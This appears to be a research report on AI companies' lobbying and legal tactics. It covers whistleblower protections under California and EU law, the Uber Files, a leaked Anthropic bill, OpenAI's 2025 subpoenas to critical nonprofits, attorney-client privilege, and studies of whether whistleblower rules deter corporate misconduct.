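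**A donation in another's name.** The senator is running for Congress. The AI company gives the $500,000 to a newly formed firm, which passes it to a super PAC and appears in the public records as the donor. Federal law forbids donating in someone else's name. It also bars federal contractors from giving to super PACs, so an AI company with defence contracts could be breaking both rules.

The group is a nonprofit and receives the money directly from the company. It runs ads calling the senator ignorant and dishonest, but it runs them long before any election and does not ask people to vote or to contact anyone. The company has no legal duty to report the payment, and the nonprofit does not have to name its donor.

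The table shows whether California's section 1102.5 would protect her.

| Whom she tells | False filing | Donation in another's name | Lawful secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| The state attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| The FEC or the US Justice Department | Yes, but neither enforces California's lobbying law | Yes | No |
| The senator under attack | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
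| A journalist or nonprofit | No | No | No |

She could also report the false filing to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces California's lobbying rules and can fine the company up to $5,000 per violation. A civil lawsuit could cost the company much more, because the court may award up to the amount it failed to report, here $500,000. California residents can sometimes bring such a suit if public prosecutors decline to, so the senator might be able to sue once the facts came out through an official investigation.

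The donation in another's name carries the largest penalties. If the company broke the law knowingly and wilfully, the civil penalty would be three to ten times the donation ($1.5 million to $5 million), and the people responsible could go to prison.

Reporting it to the FEC, however, would reveal her name to the company almost immediately, because a formal complaint must be signed and sworn, and the commission sends a copy to the accused. The law would forbid the company to punish her, but she might still prefer the Justice Department or the state attorney general's confidential hotline.

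In November 2026, the watchdog CREW made a similar complaint that relied on what outsiders could see. *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* concerns Alaska Headwaters, a nonprofit that appears to have been a front for whoever supplied millions of dollars to a super PAC. CREW was suspicious partly because the nonprofit was new and obscure. The case has no reported connection to AI.

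An employee who reveals a payment the company could lawfully keep secret sometimes has more protection than the table suggests, because section 1102.5 depends on what she reasonably believed. If she had good grounds to think the company had to report the payment, the statute would protect her even if an investigator later found that it didn't. An accountant who sees money go to an obscure group might well have such grounds. The company's election lawyer, who knows the reporting rules, would find it much harder to claim the same mistake, and attorney-client privilege would also limit what the lawyer could reveal.

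But if she knows the payment is legal and thinks the public deserves to hear about it, she has almost no protection. The federal trade secrets immunity does not help her, because it covers only reports of suspected violations. Unless the company has promised its staff more than the law requires, it can fire her even for complaining to her manager.

If the case arose in New York, the employee could take evidence of a violation to the legislator under attack, usually after telling a supervisor. Federal securities law might also help her if the company were publicly traded.

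The EU's whistleblower directive protects a broad range of workers, but lobbying is not one of the areas of EU law it covers. An employee who reported a false entry in the EU's Transparency Register might have to depend on a national law that goes further than the directive requires.

### Mark MacGann and the Uber Files

The fullest public record of a technology company's private lobbying came from Mark MacGann, who led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. In 2022 he gave the *Guardian* more than 124,000 internal records from 2013 to 2017, including emails and text messages, and the newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

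The records showed what Uber and politicians had said to one another, which no lobbying register would have recorded. Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, had privately helped the company while it was fighting regulators and taxi drivers. Uber's managers also discussed informal help from Neelie Kroes, a former European commissioner, while she still needed permission to take such work. Kroes denied having had any role with the company at that time. Other messages described a "kill switch" that cut off access to Uber's data during official raids on its offices.

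MacGann took a considerable legal risk by revealing a former employer's confidential records to a newspaper, and the EU directive would probably not have protected most of what he disclosed. He had also taken part in the conduct he was exposing. Uber blamed its previous leadership and said he was in no position to speak credibly about the company. He had recently settled a dispute with Uber over his pay, which gave it another way to question his motives. But the documents could be checked whatever his motives were. Uber does not appear to have sued him over the leak.

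The files led to a European Parliament hearing, where MacGann testified, and a French parliamentary inquiry. Macron defended what he had done and said he would do it again. The files' effect on the law is harder to show. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that makes it easier for people who work through apps to claim the rights of employees. MacGann had campaigned for it and the leak helped its supporters, but the European Commission had proposed it in December 2021, seven months before the first stories appeared.

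If an AI lobbyist in San Francisco had similar records, her legal protection would depend on what they showed and who received them. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she gave the attorney general evidence that the company was obstructing a police search. It would not protect her for releasing friendly messages between her chief executive and a governor, unless she had good reason to think they showed a violation. Nor would it protect her for leaking either set of records to a newspaper. MacGann had left Uber six years earlier and could not lose his job there, but someone still working at an AI company would risk losing theirs.

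### Anthropic's leaked bill

A leak can also change a company's lobbying while the lobbying is under way. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had disclosed in its lobbying reports that it was working on AI safety standards, but federal law did not require it to publish the text it was giving legislators.

The leaked text of Anthropic's AI safety bill contained details that a topic heading could not convey. Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic responded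 that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Anthropic's promise to rewrite that section is good evidence that publication had an effect, because it came quickly and responded to criticism of the leaked words. The effect was limited, though, because the promise covered one part of a draft, and a more precise clause is not necessarily a weaker one. The timing probably helped the critics, since a company can change a draft far more easily than Congress can change a law.

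Companies and nonprofits often suggest wording to legislators, and there was nothing improper about the bill's existence. A rule that exposed every early draft might move the discussion to phone calls. But the text mattered to people beyond the company and the offices that received it, especially in states whose laws it would have overridden.

The leaker's identity does not appear to be public. A congressional aide or a lobbyist for another organisation would not have been bound by an Anthropic employment contract. An Anthropic employee would have run the same risk as the finance worker with the lawful secret, because the company was allowed to circulate the draft and whistleblower law does not protect disclosures to Politico.

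## Subpoenas and other legal tactics: what an employee may reveal

Anyone who receives a subpoena can usually publish it, as several of OpenAI's critics did in 2025. A company's reasons for sending one are much harder to discover because it normally discusses them with its lawyers, and the law keeps those discussions confidential, usually even from a judge. An employee who reveals those discussions therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who reveals an illegal lobbying payment.

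### What OpenAI demanded

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit structure, and OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. It called his February 2025 offer to buy the company for $97.4 billion a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge let the counterclaims go ahead in August 2025. That month OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two of its smallest critics.

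The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. On 19 August a process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away, and he later received two 15-page subpoenas by email. They demanded the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's governance. The group had helped compile a 50-page report on OpenAI, partly from confidential conversations with the company's former employees. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that full compliance would have revealed those former employees' identities to OpenAI.

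By October, at least seven nonprofits had said they received subpoenas. The other five were the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the consumer campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for everything it had on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the company's restructuring.

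Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, published the nine requests the company had sent to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. *OpenAI #15*, an AI newsletter entry by thezvi, reproduced them. The table groups the requests by subject.

| What OpenAI asked Calvin for | Connection to the dispute with Musk | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk's role in founding or funding Encode | Direct | Musk would have had the same records |
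| Contact with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI | Fairly close for Musk, looser for the rest | It covers ordinary contact between allied nonprofits |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Only if a funder was passing on a rival's money | It exposes donors who have nothing to do with Musk |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance or restructuring | Weak, unless Musk was involved | OpenAI already had its own governance records |
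| Everything about SB 53 | None apparent, except for any part Musk played | It exposes a lobbying campaign on a bill that would regulate OpenAI |
| Musk's role in an open letter to OpenAI | Fairly close | The letter's organisers had campaigned for their own reasons |
| The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Direct | A nonprofit with three staff was unlikely to have anything |

### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

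Encode had filed an amicus brief (an outside party's argument to help the court) supporting some of Musk's claims. Kwon said the brief and the lack of full disclosure about Encode's funding raised "legitimate questions" about whether a competitor was behind the group. He gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas, saying those groups had campaigned against the restructuring that Musk opposed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company also wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in its competitors.

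Calvin replied that Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. According to a newsletter that MEXC reposted, Encode had received funding from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk was an adviser. This indirect connection gave OpenAI some reason to ask about the institute, but it is weak evidence that Musk directed Encode.

Other recipients had even less connection to Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) reported that Ekō had run several campaigns against Musk and had told OpenAI, before receiving its subpoena, that small donors supplied more than 70% of its money. The San Francisco Foundation said it had also already told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk. A litigant doesn't have to trust such assurances, but it can test them with a few narrow questions.

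Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, accepted that the counterclaims entitled the company to ask outsiders for evidence of harassment by Musk. But he pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that at least three of the other recipients had filed no brief. He said their criticism of the restructuring was what they had in common.

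Some evidence also supports a more innocent explanation. The litigator Ray Seilie observed that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a whole day but asked only for documents. Kwon said that requests for "all" documents are standard opening language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's foundation later gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the coalition that had challenged the restructuring, with no unusual limits on its advocacy.

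Kwon's point about standard language is fair when both sides have large legal teams, but a nonprofit with one employee has to find a lawyer before it can start negotiating a narrower request. OpenAI itself objects to broad requests when it receives them. In November 2025 it fought an order to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, arguing in a court filing that at most 0.006% of them (1,200 conversations) might support the publishers' case (OpenAI (2025)).

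The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. If so, there may be no incriminating memo for anyone to leak.

### What the subpoenas cost and what the court did

Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after receiving his subpoenas, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

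OpenAI's Joshua Achiam publicly criticized the subpoenas, warning that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the tactic. That is plausible because litigation decisions usually involve few people, so a company would also have few suspects if someone leaked them.

The magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence grew uneasy about OpenAI's wider requests. In August 2025 he wrote of "the scope of the discovery" that the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". On 29 August he blocked further requests about Musk's bid and Meta's possible part in it, at least for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper, but it suggests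 the judge would have been sceptical of the request to Calvin on the same subject.

Encode formally objected to OpenAI's subpoena and handed over nothing. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said OpenAI had not responded since. Kwon later wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the subpoena was abusive, or to have penalised OpenAI for it.

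### When a third-party subpoena is abusive

A lawyer in a federal case can sign and serve a subpoena without a judge's approval. Courts allow this because people outside the case often hold essential evidence, such as bank records showing who paid whom. The material requested must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case.

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the sender of a subpoena to "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden". A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied Rule 45 in a dispute over subpoenas to Musk's advisers.

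The recipient of a subpoena for documents normally has 14 days to object in writing. It can then withhold whatever it objected to unless the sender persuades a judge to order otherwise. Encode objected this way, which costs much less than asking a court to cancel the subpoena. But recipients who don't know the rule may hand over everything or miss the deadline.

One common objection to a subpoena is that the sender should first ask the people it is suing. NDTV reported that Meta made this argument when OpenAI sought Meta's records about Musk's bid. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann, who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) that the plaintiffs in a copyright case should first seek the information from OpenAI. Encode could have made the same argument about any records of its supposed dealings with Musk.

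Courts can penalise the sender of a subpoena for ignoring its duty under Rule 45, but an overbroad request is often not enough to justify a penalty. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California declined to punish a party for its subpoena to a women's rights nonprofit, because ordinary advocacy can produce requests that are too broad. The court said bad faith or an improper purpose could justify a penalty.

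The court also held that the nonprofit's $20,000 cost of complying was significant, so the party requesting the documents had to pay enough of it to make the rest insignificant. For the Midas Project, $20,000 would have been more than a quarter of its annual income. But this protection applies only when a judge has ordered the recipient to comply, so it does not cover what a nonprofit spends on objecting.

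A court can penalize a company for using a subpoena to harass. The toymaker Mattel was suing an artist who had photographed Barbie dolls in absurd positions, and it subpoenaed a museum whose curator was an expert witness for the artist. The trial judge concluded that Mattel wanted to harass the museum rather than obtain information, and made the company pay the museum's legal fees. The appeals court upheld the penalty in 2003. A memo showing a similar purpose could therefore be decisive evidence.

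### The First Amendment and a campaign's private messages

Nonprofits that campaign on public issues have an additional defence in the First Amendment. It can apply even if a private company asked for the documents, because a judge who orders someone to produce them is using government power.

The leading case in California arose from Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in the state. Opponents of the ban sued and asked its official sponsors for their internal campaign messages. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court blocked the request because people who fear that opponents will read their messages may be less willing to join a campaign or speak frankly within it.

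Under *Perry*, the group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from associating, for example by exposing them to harassment. The side seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that its request is narrowly drawn, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. This is much stricter than the usual test of relevance.

OpenAI's request for everything Encode had on SB 53 would probably have failed. It covered strategy messages that had nothing to do with Musk, and OpenAI could have asked only about his involvement. A request for records of money from Musk would have had a much better chance.

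*Perry* protects a campaign's private internal messages, but not its messages to the public. Encode's exchanges with legislators and former OpenAI employees are less clearly protected because they fall somewhere between the two. Those exchanges would also be the most useful to a company trying to identify its critics' sources.

### What anti-SLAPP laws reach

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit meant to silence a critic. California's anti-SLAPP law lets the critic ask a judge to dismiss the claim early. If the claim arises from speech or petitioning that the law protects, the plaintiff must show a reasonable chance of winning. A critic who gets the claim dismissed can generally recover legal fees.

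The Midas Project could have used California's anti-SLAPP law if OpenAI had sued the group for defamation over its report, but not against a subpoena, because a subpoena contains no legal claim for a judge to dismiss. Federal courts in California also refuse to apply the law to claims under federal law.

The law might even protect the company. If Encode had sued OpenAI in a California court for abuse of process (misusing a court procedure for an end outside the lawsuit), OpenAI could have filed an anti-SLAPP motion, because California courts treat steps in litigation as petitioning. A separate state rule, the litigation privilege, blocks most claims for damages over what people do in a lawsuit. If Encode had lost the motion, it would have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees.

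These rules serve a good purpose, because without them litigants could punish their opponents by filing a new suit over every aggressive letter or demand for evidence. But they leave the recipient of an abusive subpoena with little recourse besides Rule 45.

The European Union's anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to implement by May 2026, lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and penalise those who bring abusive ones. It too concerns lawsuits, and only those with a cross-border element. American subpoenas are a smaller threat to critics abroad, because collecting evidence there usually requires help from a foreign court. Page joked that living in London had protected him from one.

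### Why privilege makes legal tactics hard to expose

Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients can be honest with their lawyers. A company that could not ask in private whether a plan was legal might not ask at all. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it, even for messages she wrote or received.

Attorney-client privilege covers communications for legal advice, not every fact or email that reaches a lawyer. For example, it covers an executive's question to a lawyer about whether a subpoena would be legal. But copying in a lawyer does not make an email privileged if it is a communications director telling the policy team that a subpoena will keep a nonprofit busy until a vote. A separate rule for documents prepared for litigation might still cover that email, though courts can override that rule more easily.

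The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer does not know about the scheme. In federal court, a party who wants a judge to read the documents in private must first offer evidence supporting a reasonable belief that they might reveal such a scheme. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Zolin* (1989) that the party could use any relevant evidence for this if the party had obtained it lawfully and no court had found it privileged. A party who relies on a stolen memo may therefore fail to get the judge to read the related documents.

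A company's plan to exhaust a nonprofit with subpoenas does not clearly meet the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. The plan might be abuse of process, but California's exception requires a crime or fraud. However, a California lawyer who deliberately deceives a judge commits a crime, so the exception could apply if the company's lawyers swore that they only wanted evidence after privately agreeing that they expected none.

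In-house lawyers would often know most about such a plan, and California restricts them more than other employees. State law requires a lawyer to protect a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". A lawyer may reveal them to prevent harm only when the lawyer reasonably believes a criminal act is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. New York lets lawyers reveal information to prevent any crime, and the American Bar Association's model rules allow disclosure of some financial frauds.

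California gives in-house lawyers some protection if they raise concerns inside the company. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told its board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China, and the company fired him. In 2017 a federal jury awarded him nearly $8 million. An appeals court later overturned the verdict on his federal claim but upheld the one under California law. The trial judge had let Wadler use privileged information to prove his case, but that did not give him permission to publish it.

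### How courts opened the tobacco companies' files

Tobacco companies had their lawyers supervise some scientific research, then claimed the results were privileged. When Minnesota and a health insurer sued them in 1994, the companies withheld a vast number of documents. A court-appointed official reviewed these by category. In March 1998 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick, relying largely on the crime-fraud exception, ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of them. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and in May the companies settled for more than $6 billion.

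In 1992 H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, had also found that the exception applied, and wrote in his opinion that the industry might be the king of "concealment and disinformation". An appeals court cancelled his order because he had not followed the proper procedure, and removed him from the case because his words made him appear biased.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its files. In 1994 the copies reached Congress and the press, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company asked a California court to make the university give up its copies, but the judge refused, and the university put them online in 1995. A Kentucky court, however, had ordered Williams himself not to reveal the firm's secrets.

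Minnesota needed almost four years to get the 39,000 documents, even though the tobacco companies had misled the public for decades about a product that killed millions of people. A nonprofit that complained about one subpoena would have less evidence of fraud and far less money than the state had.

The same litigation also produced a real memo about exhausting an opponent, written in 1988 by a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds. He boasted that the company's aggressive demands for evidence had made cases very expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. A federal judge quoted the memo in 1993, when another plaintiff's law firm asked to drop her case because of its cost. The judge refused, so the firm had to keep paying for it.

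### A memo about exhausting a nonprofit

Suppose an employee in San Francisco sees a memo from her company's general counsel about a subpoena that the company has already served on a small nonprofit. The general counsel wrote that the subpoena would probably yield no useful evidence, but that answering it would use up the group's budget before a vote on an AI bill.

California's section 1102.5 would protect a report only if she reasonably believed that the plan broke a law or rule. She would have a decent argument. A lawyer who signs a federal discovery request certifies that its purpose is not to harass anyone or needlessly increase costs, and California's professional rules forbid lawyers to use tactics that have no other substantial purpose. But it is uncertain whether a court would treat a breach of procedural or professional rules as a violation that section 1102.5 covers.

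Her argument would be weaker if the memo gave both a legitimate reason for the subpoena, that it might reveal funding from a rival, and a bad one, that it would keep the nonprofit busy.

The table assumes that the memo is privileged and that she has reasonable grounds to believe the plan is illegal.

| Whom she tells | If she is not a lawyer | If she is an in-house lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Probably protected, if the manager may see the memo | Probably protected |
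| The board | Probably protected | Probably protected, and sometimes her duty |
| The attorney general or the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers | Uncertain, because the company may punish a breach of privilege | Her duty of confidentiality forbids it |
| The judge in the lawsuit | Uncertain, for the same reason | Generally forbidden, though she must not mislead the judge herself |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected, and she could lose her licence |

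The board is probably the best choice for either of them. It can withdraw the subpoena, and telling the board keeps the memo inside the company. A California lawyer must take the matter to more senior people, and if necessary to the board, when she knows that an officer's illegal conduct is likely to harm the company substantially. A $20,000 penalty would hardly harm a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a scandal might. If the board refuses to act, she can resign but still cannot reveal the memo.

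An employee who is not a lawyer could go to the attorney general, but describing the memo would be little safer than handing over a copy, since the privilege covers its contents. She would be safer reporting what she had learned elsewhere, such as a policy director's boast at a meeting about publicity. She should consult her own lawyer before copying anything.

A private letter to the judge would probably not work as she hoped. The judge would normally share it with both sides, and the company would claim privilege. If the nonprofit's lawyers called her as a witness, California law would bar the company from firing her for taking time off to obey their subpoena. The company could still object to questions about the memo.

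Sending the memo to the nonprofit might hurt the group. In California, a lawyer who receives the other side's privileged document must generally stop reading once it is clear that the document is privileged, and must notify the other side. In 2011 a state appeals court upheld the removal of a law firm that had used privileged papers its client had taken from his former employer, VeriSign. A nonprofit that lost its lawyers this way would have to pay new ones to learn the case.

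A newspaper that did nothing illegal to get the memo could usually publish it, which might embarrass the company into withdrawing the subpoena. But the company could still fire the employee or sue her over her confidentiality agreement.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* exposed

A lawsuit can force a company or its insiders to hand over records that no employee could safely leak. In July 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to provide documents about the board's brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). In October the magistrate judge ordered Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to produce a memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the board had read before it dismissed Altman. The trial judge upheld that order, MLex (2025) reported.

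Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* noted that more than 100 texts, emails and other documents then became public. They included extracts from Brockman's private journal, which the public did not know about until January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Writing a document in private does not make it privileged, and Musk's lawyers used the journal to show that Brockman had doubts about converting OpenAI to a for-profit company. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reported Brockman's testimony that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

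Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury reached that finding in two hours, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, and the judge agreed. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The documents still became public, and avoiding such disclosure is one reason companies often settle lawsuits before trial.

Evidence from one case can also help people in another. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give Brockman's journal to the plaintiffs in copyright litigation, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In May the same judge told OpenAI to give them the pre-trial testimony of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, MLex (2026) reported.

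Few critics could pay for years of litigation, as Musk did. As a party to the case, he could also demand internal records that the nonprofits could not, and this exposed Brockman's journal. The judge limited him to evidence relevant to his claims, which concerned OpenAI's structure rather than its treatment of critics. OpenAI used the same power in the same case to seek the nonprofits' private messages, which nearly exposed the Midas Project's sources.

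Some messages also disappear before a court can ask for them. In a separate lawsuit, OpenAI alleged in a February 2026 filing that Musk's companies used disappearing messages (OpenAI, 2026). Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they often cannot recover the messages.

No published exhibit from *Musk v. OpenAI* appears to explain why OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 may be able to demand the companies' internal records if their case reaches discovery. Even then, the companies could withhold what they told their lawyers about critics unless a judge found that the crime-fraud exception applied.

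## Evidence on whether whistleblowing and disclosure rules change company behaviour

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employee whistleblowers uncovered 17% of the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, more than the SEC, auditors or the media did (cited in Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, *Whistleblower Protection*, 2020).

It is much harder to tell whether protecting whistleblowers makes companies behave better. Nobody can count the misconduct that stays hidden, and a rise in reports may mean either that companies are behaving worse or that staff feel safer reporting it. Too few companies train frontier models for a useful statistical comparison. The best evidence therefore comes from accounting fraud and workplace safety, where researchers can compare many companies that a new law affected with others it affected less.

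### Accounting fraud and workplace injuries

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme started in 2011 and covered all listed US companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses companies that were already exposed to similar state laws. Some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Managers at those companies already faced the risk of paid informants, so the federal programme should have affected them less.

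Berger and Lee estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies that had not faced this risk before, relative to those that had. They used a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them, rather than counting actual frauds, so they showed only that the accounts looked cleaner. They roughly calculated that the programme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large listed companies. Wiedman and Zhu also concluded that the programme deterred aggressive accounting (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, 2018).

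Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA between 2003 and 2010 that they had suffered retaliation, according to POGO. Compared with similar companies, these firms misreported their finances less after the allegation and became less aggressive about avoiding tax. The improvement lasted for at least two more years.

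In a statement on Newswise, Wilde suggested that a complaint "puts management on notice" that regulators may look more closely. That is plausible, but a company may also improve after a bad year without a whistleblower. The comparison with other companies should account for some of this improvement, though probably not all. The sample also leaves out people who reported misconduct and suffered no retaliation, or who suffered retaliation but did not complain to OSHA.

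SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect whistleblowers but don't reward them, so the closest parallel is the protection studied in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022). In 1970, only California's courts barred employers from firing people for reasons that violate public policy, but by 1990 courts in 42 states did. Johnson and colleagues compared injury rates before and after each state adopted this rule and found that it reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%.

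This is the most encouraging result for California's approach, although whistleblowing cannot explain all of it. The rule also protected people who claimed compensation for an injury, and those claims raise an employer's insurance costs.

Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects than the courts' rule, and improved safety only where the penalties for employers were large enough. Johnson and colleagues think this is because employees can win punitive damages under the courts' rule, while breaking a typical statute cost employers less. By that standard, the $10,000 penalty for violating section 1102.5 looks far too small to deter a frontier developer. The threat of punitive damages under the older public policy rule may matter more.

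The effect was also much larger at unionised employers. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, so a unionised worker's threat to file is more credible. Lawyers and nonprofits that advise AI insiders could provide some of the same help.

### What makes employees more willing to report

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were well founded. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

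*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar summary of the same research, estimates that a law that eliminated job losses among whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. No existing law comes close, because employees usually have to lose their jobs before they can sue. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on what job protection alone could achieve in workplace safety.

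Rewards also increase reporting. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) analysed more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country but not in others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more cases.

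Dey and colleagues found little support for two arguments companies often make against rewards, that they attract bad cases and that they encourage employees to bypass internal channels. The Justice Department investigated cases in the affected areas for 36.5% longer, and slightly more of them ended in a settlement. The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem inside the company did not fall.

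In the same research, whistleblowers reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases, and companies fired the employee in more than a third. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own court filings, so they may overstate how common retaliation is. Whistleblowers' annual income was later about $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues, and the expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than 21 years of that loss. However, the researchers estimated income from typical earnings in a person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a large pay cut if the person did not move.

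Employees of AI companies can lose far more money by speaking out than a typical whistleblower reward would cover. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk, about 14 times the average expected reward under the False Claims Act. Adding a reward to California's SB 53 would not close this gap on its own, because even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation.

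### Whether officials act on the extra reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested whistleblower protection in a laboratory game. An employer could break the rules, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could investigate. The employer could fire the employee, but in some versions of the game, filing a report protected the employee from dismissal.

Their economic model predicted that protecting whistleblowers would increase reporting and reduce misconduct, but would also lead poorly performing employees to file false reports to keep their jobs. Employees did report more misconduct, but the prosecutors became less willing to act on reports, and misconduct rarely fell. False reports did not fully explain the prosecutors' caution.

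Unlike the law, the game protected every report. Real employees need reasonable grounds, and SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no rule only when they come from certain safety staff. Those limits should keep out many weak reports. Even so, the result suggests a risk for legislators who want to protect more people without hiring anyone to read their reports. An official who receives 50 vague warnings about a model may stop reading carefully and miss an important one.

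Field evidence is more favourable, at least for reports that regulators take up. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers led to larger fines for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner. Some of the difference probably reflects the cases themselves, because insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds.

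OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation complaints it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. A dismissed complaint may be true but filed too late or not covered by the statute. Even so, an employee who knew the dismissal rate would have good reason to hesitate before reporting.

### Internal reporting systems

AI companies would much rather receive complaints internally than have them reported in the press. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

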